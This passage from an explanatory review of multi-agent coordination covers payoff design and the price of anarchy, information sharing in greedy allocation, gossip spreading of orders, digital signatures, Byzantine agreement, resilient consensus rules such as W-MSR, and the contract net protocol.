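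But they do need to know the effect set. In Wolpert and Tumer's main application, the agents are routers that pass data through a network, and one routing decision can affect later traffic and what other routers learn. Wolpert and Tumer used what they call a rather poor estimate of the effect set, which leaves out most of these indirect effects. With such an estimate, the proof no longer guarantees that the payoff and the common value always rise together.

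Giving every agent the whole common value avoids this problem but creates others. Wolpert and Tumer consider it usually infeasible to measure the result for the entire network and send it to every router. A router that learns from its payoffs would also struggle to tell its own effect on the total from that of the other routers. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert therefore look for payoffs that make an agent's own effect easier to detect. A designer may subtract from $G$ any quantity that does not depend on the agent's action. Under some approximations, the best quantity to subtract is the average of $G$ over the actions the agent could have taken.

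An isolated agent has a more basic difficulty. Its marginal contribution is well defined, but the agent cannot calculate it without seeing what the others have chosen. The agents can avoid this by making their choices before they separate, with each reacting in turn to the others' plans. In some missions, an agent can instead see what it needs on the spot, as when a searcher arrives at a site and finds somebody already there.

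### Stable outcomes that are far from the best

The best joint choice is stable, but other outcomes may be stable too. Suppose agent 1 can choose site A or site B, each worth 1, while agent 2 can choose A or a worthless site C. If agent 1 takes A and agent 2 takes C, the team collects 1. Agent 1 contributes 1 at either site, so it gains nothing by moving. Agent 2 contributes nothing at C and would contribute nothing at A, because agent 1 has already taken it. The outcome is therefore stable, although the team would collect 2 if agent 1 took B and agent 2 took A.

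This does not depend on the ties. If B is worth 0.99 and C is worth 0.01, either agent would lose by moving alone, and the team collects 1.01 instead of 1.99. Like the two agents who had agreed always to go left, the team is stuck because only a change by both agents would help.

The price of anarchy for a class of missions is the lowest ratio of worst stable value to best achievable value in the class, or the limit that the ratios approach if there is no lowest one. In every mission in the class, agents that reach a stable outcome therefore achieve at least this fraction of the best achievable value.

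Useful guarantees usually require diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. A function $f$ on sets is submodular if adding an element $x$ to a small set $S$ raises $f$ at least as much as adding it to a larger set $T$ that contains $S$:

$$f(S \cup \{x\}) - f(S) \ge f(T \cup \{x\}) - f(T).$$

Searching sites fits this condition because having more searchers already out never increases what another one adds. The proofs also assume that an additional choice never lowers the value and that choosing nothing is worth zero. Turning two distant keys at the same time does not fit the condition, because turning one key adds nothing unless the other is turned too. If each agent's payoff is its marginal contribution, leaving both keys alone is stable and worth nothing, so there is no guarantee at all.

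With diminishing returns, marginal contributions guarantee at least half of the best value. Let $a$ be a stable outcome and $o$ the best one. Then

$$G(o) \le G(a) + \sum_i \big[G(o_i, a_{-i}) - G(a_{-i})\big] \le G(a) + \sum_i D_i(a) \le 2\,G(a).$$

The first step is to imagine adding all the best choices to the stable ones. This cannot lower the total, and because returns diminish, each added choice $o_i$ adds at most what it would if agent $i$ had not already chosen $a_i$. The second step follows from stability, since no agent would contribute more by switching to $o_i$. The third step holds because, with diminishing returns, the agents' marginal contributions never add up to more than the total. The example with sites A, B and C reaches exactly one half, so this guarantee cannot be improved without changing the payoffs.

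### Finding a better payoff rule

Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, showed how to calculate the guarantee for a given payoff rule and how to find the rule with the best guarantee. In their model, when $k$ agents choose a site of value $v$, the site is worth $v\,w(k)$ to the team and each of those agents receives a payoff of $v\,f(k)$. The mission determines $w$, and the designer chooses $f$. For the searchers, $w(k) = 1$ whenever at least one agent visits the site. The model also covers agents that can choose several sites at once.

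There are infinitely many possible missions, so the worst one might seem hard to find. Paccagnan and colleagues first show that it is enough to give each agent two options, its choice in the worst stable outcome and its choice in the best outcome. They then sort the sites by three numbers. For each site, $p$ agents choose it only in the stable outcome, $q$ choose it in both, and $r$ choose it only in the best outcome. If $\theta(p,q,r)$ is the total value of all sites of one type, the worst mission is the one that maximizes

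$$\sum w(q+r)\,\theta(p,q,r)$$

subject to

$$\sum w(p+q)\,\theta(p,q,r) = 1, \qquad \sum \big[p\,f(p+q) - r\,f(p+q+1)\big]\,\theta(p,q,r) \ge 0.$$

The problem is to maximize the value of the best outcome under two conditions. The first sets the value of the stable outcome to 1. The second requires that the gains each agent would get by switching alone to its choice in the best outcome add up to no more than zero. The guarantee is 1 divided by the maximum. Stability requires the second condition to hold for each agent separately, but Paccagnan and colleagues prove that using the sum gives the same answer.

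In the example of sites A and B, one agent chooses A in the stable outcome and the other chooses it in the best outcome, so A has type $(1,0,1)$. B has type $(0,0,1)$. Under marginal contributions, $f(1) = 1$ and $f(2) = 0$, so A adds $f(1) - f(2) = 1$ to the second condition and B adds $-f(1) = -1$. The sum is 0, which just satisfies the condition. The stable outcome is worth 1 and the best is worth 2, so the ratio is one half.

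The whole problem is a linear program, meaning that the unknown quantities are only multiplied by constants and added up. Standard software solves such programs quickly. Paccagnan and colleagues also show that the search for the best $f$ is a linear program, with only one more unknown than there are agents. For missions like the site search, where extra visitors add nothing, the guarantee rises to $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, with the rule

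$$f(k) = \frac{(k-1)!}{e-1}\left(e - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{1}{i!}\right).$$

Chandan and colleagues credit Gairing with an earlier proof that no rule can guarantee more for such missions. The rule gives a lone visitor the full value of a site, two visitors 41.8 percent each and three visitors 25.4 percent each. A second visitor therefore receives a share even though it adds nothing to the total.

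This payment removes the bad outcome in the example. Agent 2 now earns 0.418 by moving from C to A. Agent 1's payoff at A then drops from 1 to 0.418, so it moves to B, and the team collects 2.

The worst case of 63 percent can occur. Suppose two agents are each at a site worth 1. Each could instead visit both the other's site and a new site of its own worth 0.582. An agent that switched alone would earn 0.418 for the shared site, for a total of $0.418 + 0.582 = 1$, the same as by staying. So both may stay, and the team would then collect 2, about 63 percent of the 3.164 it would collect if both switched.

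A better guarantee does not make a rule better in every mission. Suppose the three sites are worth 30, 9 and 8 instead of 10, 9 and 8, so that the best total is 47. The equal-shares rule divides the value of a site among its visitors.

| Payoff rule | Share of a site's value for each of one, two or three visitors | Stable total with sites worth 30, 9 and 8 | Guarantee over all such missions |
|---|---|---|---|
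| Equal shares | 1, 0.5, 0.333 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Marginal contribution | 1, 0, 0 | 47 | 0.5 |
| Rule with the best guarantee | 1, 0.418, 0.254 | 39 | 0.632 |

Under the rule with the best guarantee, the searcher at the site worth 8 would earn 12.5 by joining the searcher at the richest site, so the best joint choice is no longer stable. A designer who knows the mission well may prefer marginal contributions, while one who knows little about it has reason to prefer the rule with the best guarantee.

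The guarantee also improves if returns diminish less sharply. Chandan and colleagues measure this with the curvature of the welfare function $W(k)$, the value of a resource when $k$ of the $n$ agents choose it:

$$c = 1 - \frac{W(n) - W(n-1)}{W(1)}.$$

The curvature $c$ is 1 if the last agent adds nothing and 0 if it adds as much as the first. Chandan and colleagues prove that a suitable payoff rule guarantees $1 - c/e$ of the best value when adding an agent never lowers welfare and the gain from adding it never grows as more agents join. Suppose each visitor to a site independently has a 50 percent chance of finding what is there. With two agents, the second visitor adds half as much as the first, so $c = 0.5$ and the guarantee is about 82 percent. With three agents, $c = 0.75$ and the guarantee is about 72 percent.

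Unless P = NP, which most mathematicians doubt, no efficient method can guarantee more than $1 - c/e$ for every problem with these properties, even if it runs on a central computer with all the information. Letting the agents decide for themselves therefore does not lower the worst-case guarantee, though a central planner may do better in a particular mission.

Designers can also get a better guarantee when they know exactly how returns diminish. Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in the second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, derive an exact formula for the guarantee that marginal contributions provide. With two or more agents, the guarantee is two thirds when each visitor has a 50 percent chance of success, compared with one half when additional visitors are useless.

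### When agents see only some earlier choices

So far, the agents could revise their choices until none wanted to change. Agents with little contact may have to choose once, knowing only what a few others have chosen. Gharesifard and Smith (2017), in *Distributed Submodular Maximization with Limited Information*, study agents that choose in a fixed order. Each agent sees some of the earlier choices and follows a greedy rule, taking the option that adds the most value to the choices it sees.

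If no agent sees any earlier choice, $n$ agents are guaranteed only $1/n$ of the best possible value. When each is valued alone, an agent's choice is worth at least as much as its part in the best plan. The total is therefore at least the value of the most valuable part of that plan, which is at least $1/n$ of the plan's value. If every agent sees all the earlier choices, the guarantee is half the best possible value, regardless of the number of agents.

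For the cases in between, *The Impact of Information in Distributed Submodular Maximization* (Grimsman, Ali and colleagues, 2018) gives close bounds. Two agents are linked if the later one sees the earlier one's choice. Let $\alpha^*$ here be the size of the largest set of agents with no links among them. The guarantee is at least $1/(\alpha^*+1)$ and at most $1/\alpha^*$.

In some networks, $\alpha^*$ is a fraction. It is defined as the largest possible total when every agent is given a weight and the weights in any fully linked group add up to at most 1. If five agents form a ring and each is linked only to its two neighbours, a group with no links between its members can contain at most two agents. But each agent can have a weight of one half, so $\alpha^*$ is 2.5, and the guarantee lies between 29 and 40 percent.

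For three agents, the results of Grimsman and colleagues give the exact guarantee in every case. The table applies them to searchers who choose one after another from the sites worth 10, 9 and 8.

| What the searchers see | Total collected, out of 27 | Guarantee for any three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees a choice | 10 | 1/3 |
| Searcher 2 sees searcher 1's choice | 19 | 1/3 |
| Searcher 2 sees 1's choice and searcher 3 sees 2's | 19 | 1/3 |
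| Searcher 3 sees both earlier choices, searcher 2 sees none | 19 | 1/3 |
| Searchers 2 and 3 both see searcher 1's choice | 19 | 1/2 |
| Everyone sees all earlier choices | 27 | 1/2 |

The first link nearly doubles the total in this example but does not improve the guarantee. Suppose instead that every site is worth 1, searcher 2 can go only to site X, and searchers 1 and 3 can each choose between X and a site of their own. Searchers 1 and 3 cannot see each other, so they may both pick X. Searcher 2 sees searcher 1 at X but has nowhere else to go, so the team collects 1 instead of 3. If searcher 3 had also seen searcher 1's choice, it would have gone to its own site.

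The poor results in the first row come from both the greedy rule and the lack of information. Even without seeing each other, the searchers would do better on average by choosing at random, and better still with the numbered protocol. Grimsman and colleagues present the greedy rule as only one option and leave open whether another rule would use limited information better. The greedy rule's advantage over a fixed assignment is that nobody has to know the agents' options in advance.

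### Why equal-sized groups are the best design

Grimsman and colleagues prove that when a designer can use only a limited number of links, the best arrangement is to divide the agents into groups of equal size, or as nearly equal as possible, with every link inside the groups and none between them. The only exception is when the designer can use all possible links but one. It is then best to leave out the link between the last two agents to choose, which preserves the guarantee of one half.

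The agents are split into separate groups because the guarantee depends on the largest set of agents who do not see each other's choices. If there are $r$ fully linked groups, the largest such set contains one agent from each, so it has $r$ members. The guarantee is then $1/(r+1)$, as long as at least one group has more than one member. A theorem by Pál Turán shows that no arrangement with fewer links keeps this set as small.

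Groups of equal size need fewer links in total, because a group of $s$ agents needs $s(s-1)/2$ links, a number that grows faster than the group. Ten agents need 20 links in two groups of five and 24 in groups of seven and three, though both arrangements guarantee one third.

Linking agents across groups can give a much worse guarantee than linking them within groups. Suppose the ten agents form two groups of five, and each agent sees earlier choices only in the other group. This takes 25 links, more than linking the agents within each group, but agents in the same group cannot see each other's choices, and the guarantee falls to one sixth.

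Adding links often does not raise the guarantee. With ten agents, 12 links are enough for three groups and a guarantee of one quarter. The guarantee stays at one quarter until there are 20 links, then at one third until there are 44. Links that leave the guarantee unchanged may still help in an ordinary mission, as the table for three searchers shows. Gharesifard and Smith also prove that their bound for separate groups improves somewhat when the members of each group see the last choice made in the previous group.

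These results suit missions in which agents travel in parties and have only short-range radios. The agents can share their choices within each party, and the number of parties determines the guarantee.

### What passing on options can recover

Agents can tell each other about their options as well as their choices. *The Impact of Message Passing in Agent-Based Submodular Maximization* (Grimsman, Kirchner and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of aircraft that photograph vehicles on the ground. Each aircraft has many measurements but can send only $k$ of them to a central station. It can also pass up to $m$ measurements to the aircraft that choose after it, which may send these in place of their own. Every aircraft sees all the earlier choices, so without passing measurements the group is guaranteed at least half of the best possible value.

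If $m$ is at least $k$, the best possible guarantee with $n$ agents is $n/(2n-1)$. This is two thirds for two agents, three fifths for three and about 53 percent for ten. Passing on more than $k$ measurements does not raise the guarantee. The gain is small because the early agents must decide what to use and what to pass on without knowing what the later agents have.

In favourable cases, sharing options can multiply the team's result by as much as the number of agents. Suppose one aircraft has ten valuable measurements but can send only one, while nine others have nothing useful to send. If it passes its other nine measurements to them, the team sends all ten. Sharing helps most when some agents have more good options than they can use, a benefit that the worst-case guarantee barely reflects.

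### Getting the agents to a stable outcome

The price of anarchy applies only once the agents have settled. Paccagnan and Marden describe a simple procedure for settling, in which agents take turns switching to their best option given what the others are currently doing. In their model, this always reaches a stable outcome after finitely many rounds. It can fail if agents move at the same time. Two searchers at the site worth 10 both earn nothing under marginal contributions, so both may move to the site worth 9, earn nothing there, and keep moving back and forth forever.

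Even a process that ends after finitely many rounds may take too many to be practical. Paccagnan and colleagues note that finding a stable outcome belongs, in general, to a class of problems with no known efficient method, although some missions have a structure that makes it easy. Chandan and colleagues point to a way around this, since their guarantee also covers coarse correlated equilibria, which efficient learning methods can reach. In these equilibria, the agents' joint choices can vary, but no agent would do better on average by committing to one fixed action.

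In every round, agents need to know how many others are at each site they might choose. Isolated agents therefore have to go through the rounds before they separate or whenever they meet. While apart, they can only keep their last choice or react to what they see around them.

The designer does not need to know the number of agents, the sites or their values in advance, since Paccagnan and colleagues choose the payoff rule knowing only how value depends on the number of visitors. But the agents must know the values when they choose. If a searcher has an outdated map, it calculates its payoff from the wrong values, and an action that seems to raise that payoff may lower the true total. A commander who changes the common objective creates the same problem for every agent that has not yet heard the order.

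## Proofs about spreading an order and agreeing despite faults

When a commander changes the objective in mid-mission, the order may reach only one agent directly, and the others then have to get it from each other. *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (Demers et al., 1987) addresses a similar problem on several hundred Xerox servers, each with a copy of the same directory. A change could enter at any server and had to reach all the others over a slightly unreliable network. The paper's solution was to let changes spread like an infection. Computer scientists now call such methods gossip.

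### How fast gossip spreads

In the simplest version, every agent that has the order passes it to one randomly chosen agent in each round. At first almost every contact reaches someone new, so the number of informed agents roughly doubles each round. Later, most contacts are wasted on agents that already know. For a large number of agents $n$, the expected number of rounds until everyone has the order is, up to a constant,

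$$\log_2 n + \ln n.$$

This gives about 17 rounds for a thousand agents and 34 for a million. The first term comes from the doubling and the second from reaching the last few agents.

That search goes faster if uninformed agents ask for news instead of waiting for it. An agent stays uninformed only if it asks another uninformed agent, so an uninformed share of $p$ falls to about $p^2$ in one round. If 10 percent lack the order, about 1 percent still lack it after one round of asking and 0.01 percent after two. When only informed agents make contact, about 4 percent lack it after one round and 1.6 percent after two.

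These figures assume that any agent can contact any other. If a thousand agents stand in a line and can reach only their neighbours, an order that starts at one end takes 999 rounds to reach the other. Even for their servers, Demers and colleagues could claim only that the probability of a server still lacking the change falls exponentially with time, which does not guarantee a deadline.

To save bandwidth, agents also have to decide when to stop repeating an order. If each agent stops with probability $1/k$ whenever it contacts one that already knows the order, the share $s$ that never hears it satisfies $s = e^{-(k+1)(1-s)}$, which is about 20 percent for $k=1$ and 6 percent for $k=2$. Demers and colleagues therefore had the servers occasionally compare their full contents as a backup. Agents with a single short order can instead compare orders at every meeting and never stop. Petersen,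 Spreitzer and colleagues built the storage system Bayou on such exchanges between pairs of machines, which they describe in *Flexible Update Propagation for Weakly Consistent Replication*.

### Newer orders and expired ones

If the commander numbers the orders, two agents that meet can compare numbers and both keep the order with the higher one. Orders can arrive in any sequence and any number of times without changing the result, because the highest number stays the same. After the commander issues its last order, every agent connected to the commander by a chain of later meetings ends up with that order.

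The Xerox servers used the time of each change instead of a counter, since changes could start at any server. This requires roughly accurate clocks. If one server's clock is a day ahead, its changes would override those from other servers for a day.

Until a new order reaches everyone, the team acts on a mixture of old and new orders, which can be worse than acting on the old one. Suppose the three searchers set off for the sites worth 10, 9 and 8, and the commander then learns that the richest site is empty and that a fourth site is worth 7. Without a new order, the team collects 17. If the commander redirects searcher 1 to the 9, searcher 2 to the 8 and searcher 3 to the 7, the team collects 24, provided everyone receives the order. If only searcher 2 receives it, searchers 2 and 3 both go to the site worth 8, and the team collects 8. No partial delivery of this order yields more than the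 original 17.

A better order sends searcher 1 to the new site and leaves the others where they are. It is also worth 24, and it only has to reach one agent. When several assignments must change together, the commander can name a later time for the order to take effect, so it has time to spread.

If an agent cancels an order by just deleting it, the next agent it meets may still have a copy and pass it back. Demers and colleagues had this problem with deleted directory entries and replaced them with "death certificates", dated records of the deletion that spread like any other change. These records take up space, so a server might discard them after, say, 30 days. A machine that has been out of contact for longer can then bring the old entry back. To reduce this risk, they proposed keeping copies of old certificates at a few randomly chosen servers, which they estimated could keep deletions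 on record for several years instead of 30 days. An agent with only one current order can avoid the problem by treating a cancellation as a new order and remembering its number for the whole mission.

None of this helps with an agent that nobody can reach. In that case, the commander can write an expiry time into the original order, after which the agent stops and follows a default rule, such as returning to base. If the agent is loyal and its clock is never wrong by more than ten minutes, then ten minutes after the expiry time the commander knows, without any message, that the order has lapsed. But the agent also stops when the commander would have wanted it to continue. If contact comes every ten days and orders last seven, the agent is idle for three days out of ten. If orders last thirty days, a mistaken one may stay in force for a month.

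### What a signature proves

The numbering rule lets a liar easily take over the team by inventing an order and numbering it one million, since the agents will then ignore every genuine order that follows. A digital signature, a piece of data that the commander computes from the message with a secret key, prevents this. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease assume that nobody can forge a loyal sender's signature or change the signed message unnoticed, and that everybody can check the signature. They admit that someone could always forge one by guessing the right data, but the designer can make this as unlikely as necessary.

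The agents should also not carry the signing key, because an enemy who captured one agent could then sign orders. With public-key cryptography, the agents need only a separate key that checks signatures.

A valid signature shows that somebody with the commander's key signed exactly this message. The message may still be old, other agents may have received a different one, the commander may have been wrong, or an enemy may have obtained the key.

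Signing more than the order removes some of these doubts. Lamport and colleagues add a sequence number to every message because anyone who has seen a signature can copy it. If the signature covers the number, the recipient and the expiry time, an agent that relays the order can't renumber, redirect or extend it. But the agent can still withhold the order, in which case the intended recipient continues under the old order until it hears from someone else or the old order expires.

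### Agreeing on an average

Agents without a commander in reach may have to settle a number among themselves, such as a meeting time or an estimate of a target's position. In the standard method for reaching consensus, each agent repeatedly replaces its value with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' values:

$$x_i[t+1] = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\,x_j[t].$$

The sum runs over agent $i$ and its neighbours. The weights add up to 1, and each stays above a fixed positive minimum. For example, an agent with $d_i$ neighbours can give each value the weight $1/(1+d_i)$.

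LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, describe how connected a network must be for its agents to agree. In a fixed network, the agents' values approach a common value from every starting point if and only if information from at least one agent can reach all the others. If links work in both directions, this means that the network is connected. If links come and go, it is enough that the links appearing within each successive period would together let information from at least one agent reach all the others, as long as the periods' lengths stay below some fixed limit. Agents can therefore agree even if the network is never connected at any single moment.

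The common value can differ from the average of the starting values. Suppose three agents in a line start at 2, 4 and 12, and in each round every agent takes the equally weighted average of its own value and its neighbours' values. After one round they are at 3, 6 and 8, and they eventually approach about 5.71, whereas the average of the starting values is 6. The middle agent has more influence because it has more neighbours. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) therefore describes the result in a connected network as a weighted average. To reach exactly 6, the two agents on each link must give each other's values the same weight. In this example, that weight could be one third, with each agent putting the rest on its own value.

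The method has no defence against an agent that never changes its value. If one agent keeps reporting 100, the others all drift to 100. This is useful if that agent is the commander, but a single faulty or lying agent can steer the group in the same way.

### The Byzantine generals

Lamport and colleagues asked how loyal agents can agree when some members lie. A commanding general sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution must meet two conditions:

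- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

With unsigned messages, three generals cannot tolerate even one traitor. Suppose the commander tells lieutenant 1 to attack, and lieutenant 2 reports an order to retreat. Either lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. If lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and lieutenant 1 must attack. It therefore has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant who receives an order to retreat must retreat, whatever the other reports. A traitorous commander can then order one lieutenant to attack and the other to retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants will do opposite things.

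Lamport and colleagues call this argument convincing but warn readers not to trust it, because equally plausible reasoning has led to false conclusions about such methods. They cite their earlier paper for the rigorous proof.

The general bound follows from the case of three generals. Suppose some method let six generals tolerate two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two parts, which the method can tolerate, so three generals could tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. The same argument rules out every group of $3f$ or fewer with $f$ traitors, so at least $3f+1$ generals are necessary. Lamport and colleagues prove the same bound for approximate agreement, where the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

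Four generals can tolerate one traitor. The commander sends an order to each lieutenant, the lieutenants tell each other what they received, and each follows the majority of the three orders he now has. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two correct copies out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three orders, so they reach the same decision. When there is no majority, they use an agreed default, such as retreat.

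With more than one traitor, the lieutenants must also relay the reports they receive from each other. Tolerating $f$ traitors takes $f+1$ rounds of messages, and Lamport and colleagues report a proof by Fischer and Lynch that no method can always succeed with fewer. With seven generals, two of them traitors, the last round alone can require 120 messages.

Signatures remove the need for $3f+1$ generals. Suppose a traitorous commander signs an order to attack for one lieutenant and an order to retreat for the other. When the lieutenants exchange their orders, both see two conflicting orders with the commander's signature, know that the commander is a traitor and apply the same default. A lieutenant cannot forge an order from a loyal commander. Any number of generals can therefore tolerate any number of traitors, though agreement still takes $f+1$ rounds.

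Signatures also reduce the number of links that the generals need. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026), which tests such rules on language models, restates the condition that, with unsigned messages, the network must have at least $3f+1$ agents and a connectivity greater than $2f$. Connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal splits the network. If only $2f$ agents stand between the commander and a lieutenant, and $f$ of them lie, the lieutenant may receive as many copies of a false order as of the real one and be unable to tell which is real. With signatures, one chain of honest agents is enough, so the method works whenever the loyal generals form a connected network among themselves.

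All of this assumes that messages arrive and that a general can notice when one is missing, which requires an upper limit on delays and a clock that roughly agrees with the sender's. Agents that are out of contact for unknown periods do not meet these conditions, so they have to run such a method before they separate or while they are together. A broken link does less harm when messages are signed, because it then only removes one link from the network instead of counting as another faulty general.

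### Discarding the extremes

Methods for agreeing despite liars often require each agent to know the layout of the whole network, which is unrealistic for a moving team. LeBlanc and colleagues analyse a rule called W-MSR, short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced, for which an agent needs only its neighbours' values and a limit $F$ on how many of those neighbours may be lying. In each round, the agent:

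1. collects its neighbours' values;
2. discards the $F$ highest of those above its own value, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$;
3. discards the $F$ lowest of those below its own value in the same way;
4. moves to a weighted average of its own value and the remaining ones.

Suppose $F = 1$ and an agent at 2 hears 1, 3 and 100. It discards 100 and 1, and with equal weights it moves to the average of 2 and 3, which is 2.5. A plain average of all four values would move it to 26.5. The agent never needs to know who sent the false value, and it may discard values from honest agents, as it probably did with the 1.

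This rule keeps every honest agent within the range of the honest agents' starting values, whatever the network looks like. If an honest agent used a value higher than every honest agent's value, it must have discarded $F$ others at least as high, which would also have come from liars. It would then have $F+1$ lying neighbours, one more than the assumption allows. The same argument applies to low values.

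### Why connectivity is not enough

Staying in range does not guarantee that the agents agree. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, describe a network of two equal groups in which each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to exactly one agent in the other. With eight agents, the connectivity is 4, more than enough for one liar under the condition that Anand and Pappas restate. But if one group starts at 0 and the other at 10, with $F = 1$ and no liars, every agent discards the one value it receives from the other group as extreme, so the groups stay at 0 and 10 forever.

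The groups have four links between them, but no single agent hears enough from outside its own group. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore use a different measure. A group is $r$-reachable if at least one member has $r$ or more neighbours outside it. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two groups with no members in common, at least one is $r$-reachable. They prove that W-MSR brings the honest agents to a common value if the network is $(2F+1)$-robust and no honest agent has more than $F$ lying neighbours.

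This follows from comparing the honest agents with the highest values to those with the lowest. In a $(2F+1)$-robust network, some agent in one of these groups, say the high one, has at least $2F+1$ neighbours outside its group. At most $F$ of them lie, so at least $F+1$ are honest agents with lower values. The agent discards at most $F$ low values, so at least one lower value enters its average and pulls it down. The gap between the two groups therefore cannot last. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) notes that $2F$-robustness is not enough, because for every $F$ the rule fails in some $2F$-robust network.

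The table shows what happens when the two groups of four have more links between them.

| Links from each agent to the other group | Links in total | Connectivity | Robustness | Liars tolerable with full knowledge of the network | Lying neighbours covered by the W-MSR guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 28 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

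The simpler rule thus needs many more links for the same protection. It needs less robustness if the whole team has at most $F$ liars and each liar sends the same value to all its neighbours, as happens when agents broadcast by radio. The exact condition is then that, for any two separate groups, either all members of one group have at least $F+1$ neighbours outside their own group, or at least $F+1$ agents across the two groups do. One well-connected agent is not enough because it may be a liar.

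Zhang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given network is $r$-robust is coNP-complete for any $r$ of 2 or more, so no efficient general method of checking is known. Building a robust network is easier than checking one. Five agents who all hear each other are 3-robust, and the network stays 3-robust if every newcomer links to three existing members. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) states that if each agent stops hearing up to $k$ of its neighbours, an $r$-robust network remains at least $(r-k)$-robust. A team that needs 3-robustness and expects each agent to lose one incoming link should therefore start out 4-robust.

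Large random networks tend to be robust without special design. Zhang and colleagues show that if every possible link exists with the same probability, the network becomes $r$-robust at about the same density at which it becomes $r$-connected. For a thousand agents, their formula gives an average of about 11 neighbours for the network to be 3-robust, compared with 7 for it to be connected at all. Robots with short-range radios form a different kind of network, because nearby robots are much more likely to be linked. Zhang and colleagues cover range-limited links only for agents spread along a line, where robustness and connectivity again coincide.

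A commander can also use W-MSR to spread a numerical order by having leaders hold that number fixed. According to *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024), the followers are sure to adopt the number if every possible group of followers has a member with at least $2F+1$ neighbours outside the group. This condition requires some follower to hear at least $2F+1$ leaders directly, because all the followers together count as one group. Protection against one liar therefore takes three leaders with the same order, whereas a signed order needs one sender and a chain of honest agents.

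### Agreeing on the wrong goal

Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a liar can still influence the result if it avoids extreme values. Suppose four honest agents at 4, 5, 5 and 6 all hear each other and a liar who reports 4. With $F = 1$ and equal weights, the honest agents move to 4.5, 4.67, 4.67 and 5. Their average falls from 5 to about 4.71 in one round, when it would have stayed at 5 without the liar. The liar can keep lowering their average by always copying the lowest honest value.

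Some goals also make no sense when averaged. If half the team wants to meet 2 kilometres along a river and the other half wants to meet at 10, they may agree on 6, where landing may be impossible. LeBlanc and colleagues defend their requirement only when any value within the honest range is acceptable. To choose between separate sites, agents should vote or follow an order. Voting avoids a meaningless compromise, but the majority may still choose a bad site.

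Lee and colleagues consider questions that have a known right answer. To filter out wrong answers, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself and can discard those it scores lowest. This protects the team only as far as the agents can recognize a good answer.

The Byzantine generals' method has a similar limit. It ensures only that all loyal agents use the same input, so if a faulty radar sends a meaningless reading, they will all act on it. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommend using several separate radars for important inputs, along with a method for agreeing on each radar's reading. The extra sources help only if their errors are independent. Three searchers who left with copies of the same outdated map will confirm one another's mistakes, even if all are loyal and every message is genuine.

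## Simulations of designed teamwork

Each result proved so far covers one part of teamwork, such as agreeing on a number or passing on an order. A team also has to divide up its tasks, notice when one is finished and carry on when a member stops communicating. Since the late 1970s, researchers have designed procedures for all of this by hand and tested them mostly in simulation. The procedures differ mainly in how much the agents agree on before they separate and how much they settle later by message.

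### Announcing, bidding and awarding

The contract net leaves nearly everything to messages. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, treats the distribution of tasks as a negotiation between agents that have work to hand out and agents that may be able to do it:

1. An agent with a task, called the manager, announces it, along with who is eligible and when bidding closes.
2. Eligible agents that are free compare the announcements they have heard and bid on the one that suits them best.
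3. The manager compares the bids and awards the task to the best bidder, called the contractor.
4. The contractor does the task and reports the result. It can also split the task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager too.

No agent needs a list of who can do what, because the bids supply this information when it is needed. Smith's *A Framework for Distributed Problem Solving* calls this mutual selection because both sides have a choice.

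For the best-placed agent to get a task, the announcement, the bid and the award must all arrive. If each message independently has a 10 percent chance of getting lost, all three arrive only 73 percent of the time. If an announcement or a bid is lost, the second-best agent usually gets the task. Losing an award is worse, because the manager then treats the task as assigned when no agent is working on it. The manager can announce the task again if it receives no report by a deadline, but if only the report was lost, a second agent will repeat finished work. Between the award and the report, the contractor can work without any contact.

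Smith demonstrated the procedure on a network of sensors, and in *Applications of the Contract Net Framework* (1980) used it to divide a search among processors, with a chess puzzle as the example. These demonstrations show that the procedure can organize the work, but they are weak evidence about how a team would perform over a bad communication link.

### Working from incomplete results

The contract net assumes that an agent can finish the tasks it takes on. Victor Lesser and Daniel Corkill considered tasks for which no single agent has enough information. The usual remedy was to send each agent all the data it needed, which used a lot of bandwidth and kept agents waiting. In their alternative, "functionally accurate, cooperative" problem solving, agents exchange partial results that may be wrong and correct them against each other, without stopping work to wait for messages.

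*A Retrospective View of FA/C Distributed Problem Solving* (Lesser, 1991) describes two agents, A and B, that listen for aircraft in overlapping regions. An aircraft crosses from A's region into B's, and its sound also produces a false echo. A's sensor misses the aircraft at times 4 and 5. On its own, A would combine the real signals from times 1 to 3 with the echo from times 4 to 7 and conclude that the whole track was an echo. B has followed the aircraft from time 5 onwards, but over too short a distance to be sure of it. When B sends its partial track, A can see that it continues A's own early signals, assume that its sensor missed two readings, and treat only its later signals as an echo. Choosing the better of the agents' first answers would not have helped, because neither was right.

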